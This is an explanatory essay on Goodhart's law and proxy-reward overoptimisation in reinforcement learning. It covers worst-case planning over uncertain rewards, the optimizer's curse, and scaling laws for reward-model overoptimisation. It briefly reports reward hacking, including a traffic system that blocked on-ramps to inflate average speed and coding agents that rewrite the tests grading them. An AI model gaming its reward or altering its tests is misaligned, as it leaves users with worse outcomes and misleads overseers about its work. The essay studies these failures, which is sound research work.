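# Goodhart's Law and Treating an Uncertain Reward as an Adversary's Choice

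## Proxy rewards, Goodhart's law and what it means to assume an adversary

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, with central banks and the money supply in mind. Artificial intelligence researchers now cite it because they train systems to maximise a number that only approximates what they want, and a system that optimises that number hard enough can make the real outcome worse.

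Some responses to Goodhart's law treat the gap between the measure and the goal as if an opponent had designed it. The planner considers every goal consistent with the evidence, assumes that the real one is whichever is worst for the plan being evaluated, and looks for a plan that still does acceptably well. Describing this precisely requires terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

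### Rewards, policies and visit frequencies

At each step the system is in some state (a description of its current situation) and takes an action, which leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$. Later rewards usually count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead gets the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is the average discounted total,

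$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

There is a second way to write the same quantity, and nearly everything that follows depends on it. Instead of adding up rewards in order of time, group them by where they came from. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, scale it so that the frequencies sum to one, which is the job of the factor $1-\gamma$ above. The return is then a sum of visit frequencies times rewards:

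$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

A policy that spends 70% of its discounted time on pairs worth 1 and 30% on pairs worth −2 has a return of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Some papers, including *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), leave out the scaling factor, so their frequencies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, but this changes nothing of substance. The policy determines the frequencies and the reward function determines the values, so an error in the reward for one pair changes the return by the size of the error times the policy's frequency of visiting that pair.

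The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the designers would want, and the system does not observe it. The system instead maximises a proxy reward, which is normally an imperfect stand-in. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives examples from outside computing, such as test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Neth also notes that a proxy may leave out some of the things that matter, include them all but weigh them wrongly, or measure something else that merely correlates with the goal. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the proxy for today's language models is typically a network trained to predict human preferences, the verdict of another AI model, or an automatic check such as a unit test for code.

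Designers usually trust a proxy because they have found it roughly reliable under a reference policy, which is a known, ordinary way of behaving. Laidlaw and colleagues, who call this the base policy, give the example of a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive as they usually do, higher speeds and shorter commutes go together, so average speed is a sensible choice. But a system trained hard on this proxy used its cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely and the average speed rose, while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

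Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward begins to fall. It is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

### Goodhart's remark and its four variants

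In the early 1970s central banks began using monetary targets to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply whose relationship with nominal incomes had been steadiest until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he quotes a remark attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

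Goodhart stated the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia's research bibliography identifies "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the paper that first refers to it. Goodhart later described the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

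Goodhart's explanation was that people respond to targets. Those controlled by a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set it have a reason to show success. But a statistical relationship can also collapse when nobody is reacting to a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms of collapse, which often occur together.

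In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable because it affects every inexact measure.

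Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, wind speed and height are related in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who learned the rule at low altitude and used height to find the strongest wind would go wrong above that layer. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. They add that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

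Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal, but intervening on the proxy does not improve the goal. Grades go along with learning, but a teacher who simply changes the grades adds nothing to what the pupils know. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe how a version of this could occur in language models. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are both long and good, a reward model (a network trained on human or other judgements to predict reward) may learn to score length. Optimising against it then yields longer answers of no higher quality. They expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, so the two are harder to distinguish in practice than by definition.

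The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. They also connect the variant with Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more prone it is to corruption. For a trained system, Gao and colleagues took adversarial Goodhart to mean that the policy actively manipulates the proxy, and in 2022 they considered their own models too weak to do that. Such manipulation is now commonly catalogued. For example, the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues includes coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade them.

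The fourth category fits a little awkwardly with the rest. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objected that "adversarial" was too broad, and that it involved agents while the regressional and extremal variants had statistical definitions. Its author later more or less accepted mixing the two. The mismatch still matters because "adversarial" has another use in this field, which involves no agent except the planner.

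### An adversary that nobody believes in

Suppose that the planner does not know the true reward but can narrow it down to a collection of candidates, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. The planner can then imagine an opponent who looks at the chosen policy and picks from $\mathcal{U}$ the reward function under which that policy does worst. Choosing the policy that fares best against this opponent means solving

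$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{U}}\;J(\pi,R).$$

To evaluate the formula, we first compute each policy's return under every candidate reward and keep the lowest. The maximin policy is the one whose lowest return is highest.

In the traffic case, suppose the true reward is based on either average speed or commuting time. With invented numbers, blocking the on-ramps scores 10 under the speed candidate and −4 under the commuting candidate, while merging normally scores 5 and 3. The worst cases are −4 and 3, so the maximin choice is to merge normally. The planner gives up a possible 10 to be sure of at least 3. Other rules weigh the candidates by their probabilities, or compare each policy with the best one available under each candidate.

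The adversary is imaginary. The true reward was fixed before the planner started, and it does not respond to the policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes an "imagined adversary" that modifies the reward function. An engineer who designs a bridge for the heaviest load in the building code reasons the same way, without supposing that a saboteur will drive that load onto it.

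Planning for the worst reward in $\mathcal{U}$ guarantees that, if the true reward lies in $\mathcal{U}$, the chosen policy's true return is at least the worst-case value. This holds whether the gap between the proxy and the true reward came from malice, bad luck or an honest mistake, but not if the true reward lies outside $\mathcal{U}$. Karwowski and colleagues, whose set contains all rewards within a given angle of the proxy, note that if the angle is too small, the resulting policy may do as badly as one that naively maximised the proxy.

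The two senses of "adversarial" also call for different remedies. A government can respond to cobra breeders by changing the bounty or keeping its measurements secret, though the breeders will adapt. Secrecy doesn't help with an unknown reward function, because there is no one to hide information from. More evidence does help, because it shrinks the set of possible reward functions.

The set $\mathcal{U}$ must be limited. If it contained every conceivable reward function, every policy would have a worst case of minus infinity and the formula could not rank them. The limits often come from the reference policy. For instance, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) admits only rewards that have a stated correlation with the proxy on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Such evidence is weaker for states and actions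 that the reference policy seldom visits, so a planner needs to know how far a new policy strays from it.

### Measuring distance from the reference policy

The basic quantity is the density ratio, the number of times more often the new policy does something than the reference policy does:

$$L(s,a)=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Its average under the reference policy is always 1, because both sets of frequencies sum to one. Whatever the new policy does more often, it must pay for by doing something else less often. Two summaries of this ratio recur throughout the literature. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of the ratio under the new policy:

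$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\log L].$$

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio under the reference policy. Since the mean is 1, this equals the average of $L-1$ under the new policy, which is the form that Laidlaw and colleagues use:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[(L-1)^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[L-1].$$

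The KL and chi-squared penalties are both zero when the policies behave identically, and both are infinite when the new policy does something the reference policy never does. Between these extremes they differ greatly. If a rare action becomes ten times more frequent relative to the reference, the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies is multiplied by ten, while the logarithm of that ratio rises by 2.3. Laidlaw and colleagues say that the KL penalty grows linearly in the log-ratio and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. Standard training on human feedback uses the KL penalty, with an earlier copy of the language model as the reference.

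### Three actions

This example combines these ideas and is small enough to work by hand. It has one decision among actions A, B and C, with no later steps, so the occupancy measure is just the probability of each action. The last three columns give the density ratio and the two divergences for a policy that always takes the given action.

| Action | Reference probability | Proxy score | Density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
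|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 11.1 | 2.41 | 10.1 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 100 | 4.61 | 99 |

The reference policy earns an average proxy score of 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.12. A system that maximises the proxy always takes C and scores 3, twenty-five times the reference average. Always taking C is about twice as far from the reference policy as always taking B when measured by KL divergence, and nearly ten times as far when measured by chi-squared divergence.

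The score of C may be wrong, and the reference policy takes C only once in a hundred decisions, so there has been little chance to find out. If the true reward of C were −7, the average under the reference policy would fall from 0.12 to 0.02, which a designer might never notice. Under the policy that always takes C, the same error would lower the average from 3 to −7. But if the score of B is right, C is still the better action as long as its true reward is above 1, so avoiding C because of a small error would sacrifice reward. The example doesn't yet specify how large the error could be or how likely it is. Which action, or which mixture of the three, should the planner choose?

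## How selecting for a high score also selects for error

In the three-action example, C's winning score of 3 may reflect a good action, a large positive error or some of each. This is an instance of regressional Goodhart, in which an error that averages zero over all the options can still be large for the highest-scoring one.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

Let each candidate (an answer, a plan, a job applicant) have a true value $X$, and let the proxy be $S = X + Z$, where $Z$ is an error. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The variances add, so the proxy has variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 proxy scores averages $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.58$.

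$X$ and $Z$ are interchangeable in the sum, so they have the same expected value given that $S = s$. The two expected values add up to $s$, so each is $s/2$. The winner therefore has an expected true value of 2.29 and an expected error of 2.29, although a candidate picked at random has an expected error of zero.

If the variances differ, the score divides in proportion to them. For normal variables with mean zero, the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reduces to

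$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The next table applies it to the best of 1,000 candidates, with the standard deviation of the true value fixed at 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected score | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

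Of these three proxies, the noisiest gives the highest top score, but the option it selects is the least valuable, so anyone who compared the proxies by their top scores would choose the wrong one.

Still, the winner in every row is better on average than a random pick, which would have an expected true value of 0. Picking with perfect knowledge would give 3.24. With equal variances, a candidate that scores 4.58 has less than one chance in a thousand of being worse than average. Searching more candidates also helps. The best of 10,000 has an expected true value of 2.72, up from 2.29, although its expected shortfall from its score grows by the same amount.

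### The optimizer's curse and its correction

Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When a decision-maker picks the alternative with the highest estimated value, it turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

The result doesn't depend on normal errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let $\mu_i$ be the true values and $V_i$ the estimates, let $k$ be the chosen option and $m$ the one that is really best. Then

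$$\mu_k - V_k \;\le\; \mu_k - V_m \;\le\; \mu_m - V_m.$$

The first step holds because $k$ had the highest estimate, and the second because $m$ has the highest true value. The estimates don't affect which option is $m$, so the error in $m$'s estimate averages zero. The average surprise at the chosen option is therefore zero or negative, and it is zero only if the decision-maker is certain to pick the best option.

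The curse is larger when there are more options and when their values are closer together. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, quotes figures from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook for options that are all equally good. The average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options and about 2 with thirty. It is smaller when the options differ in value. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported an average disappointment of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation. At that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

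Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is that the naive estimate of what a decision will bring is too high, not that the optimizer decides badly. In the best-of-1,000 example, no other way of using the scores would find a better candidate, but it would be a mistake to plan on getting 4.58.

Smith and Winkler propose that the analyst start with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates, and use Bayes' rule to update it with the estimates and what is known about their errors. The analyst then ranks the options by their posterior means. With normal distributions, this pulls each estimate towards the prior mean by the fraction in the formula above, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. In our example, a score of 4.58 shrinks to 2.29, which is the winner's average true value. The correction also works for the selected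 option because the posterior mean already conditions on all the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates.

When the errors differ in size, shrinkage can also change the choice. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are averages of noisy observations made under the reference policy. B turns up nine times as often as C, so C's error variance is nine times as large, say 4.5 compared with 0.5 for B. If the prior for true rewards has mean 0 and variance 1, B's score shrinks from 1 to 0.67 and C's from 3 to 0.55, while A's stays at 0. A planner who maximises expected reward should then always take B rather than mix. But if the prior variance were 4, the estimates would be 0.89 for B and 1.41 for C, and the planner should take C.

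So the correction depends on the accuracy of the prior and the error model. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that the guarantee fails when the assumed prior differs from the real distribution, and that people's priors are usually too wide. If the planner in the best-of-1,000 example assumed a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, the winner's estimate would shrink only to 3.67, and its true value would still fall short of that by 1.38 on average. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that different objectives, such as estimating the selected winner's value and minimising regret, call for different corrections.

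A planner with a second, independent set of estimates doesn't need a prior. It chooses with one set and values the winner with the other, whose errors played no part in the selection. Machine learning researchers do this when they hold back test data. In reinforcement learning, ordinary Q-learning values an action partly by the highest estimate at the next state, which inflates the result. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning instead uses one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to value it. The approach only works if the errors in the two sets are independent.

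### How the tail of the error matters

When errors are normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. This isn't true of all errors. It depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

If two candidates have true values of 1 and 0 but the same proxy score $m$, their errors are $m-1$ and $m$ respectively. If $p$ is the probability density of the error, a score of $m$ is $p(m-1)/p(m)$ times as likely for the better candidate as for the worse one. The table gives this ratio for three kinds of error.

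| Error distribution | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 90 | 36,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to $x^{-3.5}$ | 11 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

A score of 11 could come from a good candidate with a true value of 1 and an error of 10, or from a candidate with a true value of 0 and an error of 11. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 11 is so much rarer than an error of 10 that the good candidate is by far the better explanation. But if errors follow a power law, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is hardly any evidence about the true value.

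In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) modelled the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, which they assumed was independent of the goal except in one worst case. They then computed the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring fraction of candidates. They called it a weak Goodhart's law when that correlation vanishes, so further optimisation is useless, and a strong one when it turns negative, so further optimisation does harm.

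When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls to zero extremely slowly as selection tightens, and the expected goal keeps rising. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential, the expected goal rises to a plateau. For a discrepancy with mean 0.2, the formula gives a plateau of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. With the same uniform goal, a power-law discrepancy produces the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which the expected goal rises and then falls back towards 0.5. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. When the goal's tail is thicker, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest scores.

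El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how narrowly one can safely select when the discrepancy between measure and goal has thick tails. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal doesn't justify selecting more narrowly than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't apply to the normal example above, where picking one candidate in 1,000 is clearly worthwhile even though the correlation is only 0.71. It can be too strict even for thick tails. In one of their cases where both tails were power laws, the harm began only at about the top one in four million.

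If the error does not depend on the true value, raising a candidate's true value can only improve its chance of winning. The winner's expected true value is therefore never below that of a candidate picked at random, however thick the tail, though the error can remove all the benefit of selection.

### When the error depends on the true value

That floor disappears once bad candidates have larger errors than good ones. Suppose that 99% of candidates are ordinary, with true values and errors both standard normal as before. The other 1% are broken, with a true value of −5 and errors that still have mean zero but a standard deviation of 5. Among candidates that score above 3, about 3% are broken and the average true value is 1.5. Among those that score above 6, about 93% are broken and the average is −4.4.

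The errors in this example are normal within each group, so selection can do harm without power laws. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version, in which normal errors vary most at low true rewards and the selected candidate has a lower true reward than a random one. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the discrepancy has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Selecting ever higher scores then drives the expected goal to minus infinity, even though a designer who checked the proxy's bias and variance at every value of the goal would find nothing wrong.

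Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and sort outcomes by what happens as the selection threshold rises. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays correlated with the goal and the expected goal approaches its maximum. In the benign form, the correlation vanishes but the expected goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak form, the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper uses the labels differently, so a goal that rises and then falls back to its ordinary average is strong under their definition but weak under this one.

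They analyse two kinds of dependence. In one, the goal $G$ and the discrepancy $\xi$ are jointly normal, and $G$ has the larger variance. With $a$ and $b$ for the variances of $G$ and $\xi$, and $c$ for their covariance, the expected goal above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid G+\xi>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The expected value of $G$ grows without limit, so the effect is benign whether or not the goal and the error are dependent. The assumption that $G$ has the larger variance matters because it guarantees that the numerator $a+c$, the covariance between the proxy and the goal, is positive. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the covariance would be negative, and selection would lower the goal from the start.

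In the other case the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the discrepancy has a power-law tail whose large values occur mostly when the goal is small. As the threshold $m$ rises, the expected goal falls towards its minimum of zero, roughly as $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is now the smallest possible discrepancy and $b$ is the exponent of its tail. With $\eta=1$ and $m=10$, the expected goal is roughly 0.01 for $b=3$ and 0.0001 for $b=5$. A larger $b$ means a thinner tail, so here a thinner tail lowers the expected goal more, which is the reverse of the pattern under independence. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing how the error varies with the goal, as well as the tail of the error.

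Maier, Maier and David (2025) read these theorems more pessimistically in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because real discrepancies are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a benign outcome, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems do support the worry about the breaking point, since proxies with the same average accuracy can behave quite differently at the highest scores. But they do not establish what is typical, because each describes one chosen pair of distributions as selection increases without limit. How often real proxies resemble the harmful pairs has to be measured.

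### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

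They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, just as in the example of 1,000 candidates. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for 1,000 samples. The gold reward, counted from its starting level, followed these curves:

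$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples, then falls slowly, to 1.16 at 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ form from data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller $\beta$, so optimisation did less damage. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

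The normal-error calculation explains part of this shape. The expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is nearly proportional to $d$, so selection with independent normal errors produces a rising line and cannot produce the fall. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that either the errors broke those assumptions or another mechanism was involved. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimised answers move away from those the proxy was trained on.

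The main limitation of this experiment is that it used a model as the truth. The curves show the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data, but not the gap between labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this, giving the example of raters who choose an answer that only appears to match their intent.

Later work extended the curves without removing this limitation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The 2022 reinforcement learning curve fitted the resulting win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data do not determine the exact formula.

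The 2022 experiment also left open how the amount of preference data enters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up that question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. They modelled true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and proved that a policy within KL divergence $K$ of the reference, using $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

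$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For the best of 1,000, $K$ is 5.9 and the divergence part of the bound gives 3.44 standard deviations, slightly above the 3.24 that perfect selection achieves. The data part means that moving further from the reference stops paying once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, because the comparisons can't distinguish among any more candidates.

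In their experiments, the peak gold reward rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as $M$ went from 600 to 300,000. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The trend persisted when they added noise that changed a third of the labels, though for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to using noisy feedback to choose among independent normal draws, which is close to the simple case above. They also used a model as the true reward.

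Evidence on the tails so far is fairly reassuring. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that heavy-tailed error could defeat a KL penalty, but they found the reward models they tested consistent with light-tailed error. Gui and colleagues found few tail failures on tasks with checkable answers, all of them in code generation.

### Selection compared with an adversary

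In the normal example, the average size of an error, ignoring its sign, is 0.80. A designer could measure that figure correctly by testing the proxy on randomly chosen candidates. But the error at the winner averages 2.29, because the winner was selected for its high score. A guarantee about average error therefore doesn't hold for the chosen option, even when nobody has tampered with the proxy, and the pessimist is right to expect a bad error there.

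An adversary who could decide which of the 1,000 errors goes with which of the 1,000 true values could do far more damage than chance does. The adversary could give the largest error, about 3.2, to one of the ten worst candidates, and pair the remaining errors so that good candidates get negative ones and score near zero. The bad candidate would then win with a score of about 0.9 and a true value of about −2.3. When the errors are paired with candidates at random, the average error is the same, but the winner's true value averages +2.29.

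## When an optimiser with no ill will does what an adversary would do

Competition for resources can cause the kind of damage an adversary would choose, even when there is no adversary. If a proxy leaves out something people value, and that thing uses time, money or attention, removing it frees those resources for what the proxy measures.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. They describe the state of the world by a list of numbers, or features, each of which measures something that people care about. The true utility $U$ is the true reward of a state, and it depends on every feature. The proxy depends on only some of them. The argument rests on four assumptions:

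- True utility and the proxy are continuous, and each goes up whenever a feature that it includes goes up.
- A state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed budget, and every feature adds to the cost.
- Each feature has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The system changes the state gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

The theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. Suppose one were still above its floor. The system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed budget on a feature the proxy includes. So the process would not yet have reached the highest proxy value.

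The proof doesn't depend on the system's motives or the algorithm it uses. The system need not represent the omitted features, let alone aim to harm them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about cost, which implies that lowering any feature frees resources. That is false when features support one another. A factory whose output depends on its workers' health can't maximise output by letting their health collapse, even if its proxy counts only output.

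Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the system starts with invented values of 3 for revenue and quality and 6 for diversity and well-being. If it shifts resources evenly, it passes through the best possible state, with every feature at 5, and true utility rises from 18 to 20. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and quality are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a true utility of 14.1.

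### Two starting points

The theorem describes where the features end up, which is not the same as saying that people end up worse off. Neth has a smaller example that separates the two. There are two features, $x$ and $y$, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

The best state has $x=y=3.32$ and a true utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead takes $y$ to zero and $x$ to $\log_2 19$, or about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. The table follows one path from the state (3, 3), on which the system uses up the spare budget before cutting $y$.

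| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | Budget used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 20 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Most of the loss comes at the end, where $y$ falls by 2 points as $x$ gains its last quarter of a point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility it adds per unit of budget. At (4, 2) the sensitivity of $y$ is four times that of $x$, so a designer who could see both would already be moving resources from $x$ to $y$.

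If the system instead starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, it ends in the same place, with $y$ at zero, but true utility rises to 4.25. People are slightly better off, even though the system has treated $y$ exactly as an adversary who wanted to eliminate beauty would.

### When is the harm guaranteed?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that would guarantee harm. Their condition is that, for every level $u$, the set of states that fit the budget and have a true utility of at least $u$, ignoring the floors, is compact. Roughly, this means that moving the state far enough in any direction will either break the budget or bring true utility below $u$.

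They proved that the condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in the following sense. For any level $u$ and any feature the proxy omits, that feature can have a floor low enough that maximising the proxy drives true utility down to $u$ or below.

Neth's example satisfies the condition, so lowering the floor of $y$ should make the outcome arbitrarily bad. The final true utility is −5.7 with a floor of −10 instead of 0, and −95.7 with a floor of −100. However far the floor drops below 0, the proxy rises by less than 0.08, because $x$ can never exceed $\log_2 20$, or about 4.32. A maximiser still lowers $y$ for that small gain because the proxy gives $y$ no weight.

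An example in which compactness fails shows why the condition is needed. Let the constraint be $x+y\le 5$, true utility $x+2y$ and the proxy $y$. Each unit of $x$ that the system gives up allows one more unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much. The omitted feature, $x$, still falls to its floor, but this also maximises true utility, wherever the floor is.

The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) needs a budget whose trade-offs lead the system towards an arbitrarily bad region. The last example also contains arbitrarily bad states, with both features far below zero, but maximising $y$ never leads to them. One NeurIPS reviewer summarised the result as saying, roughly, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. By leaving out the budget, this summary makes the theorem sound close to trivial.

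One of Neth's two other objections to compactness is that it is too weak, since it implies harm only if some floor is low enough. The system that starts at (2, 2) satisfies compactness and does no harm, because $y$ runs out before true utility falls below 4.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any true utility with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even when there is such a limit. Neth's example uses an S-shaped function to squeeze $x+y$ into the range from 0 to 1. Compactness no longer holds, but the ranking of states stays the same, so maximising $x$ still leads to the wrong corner. However, the mistake lowers true utility only from 0.999 to 0.986 on this scale. We can tell from the ranking alone that a proxy fails, but not how much the failure matters.

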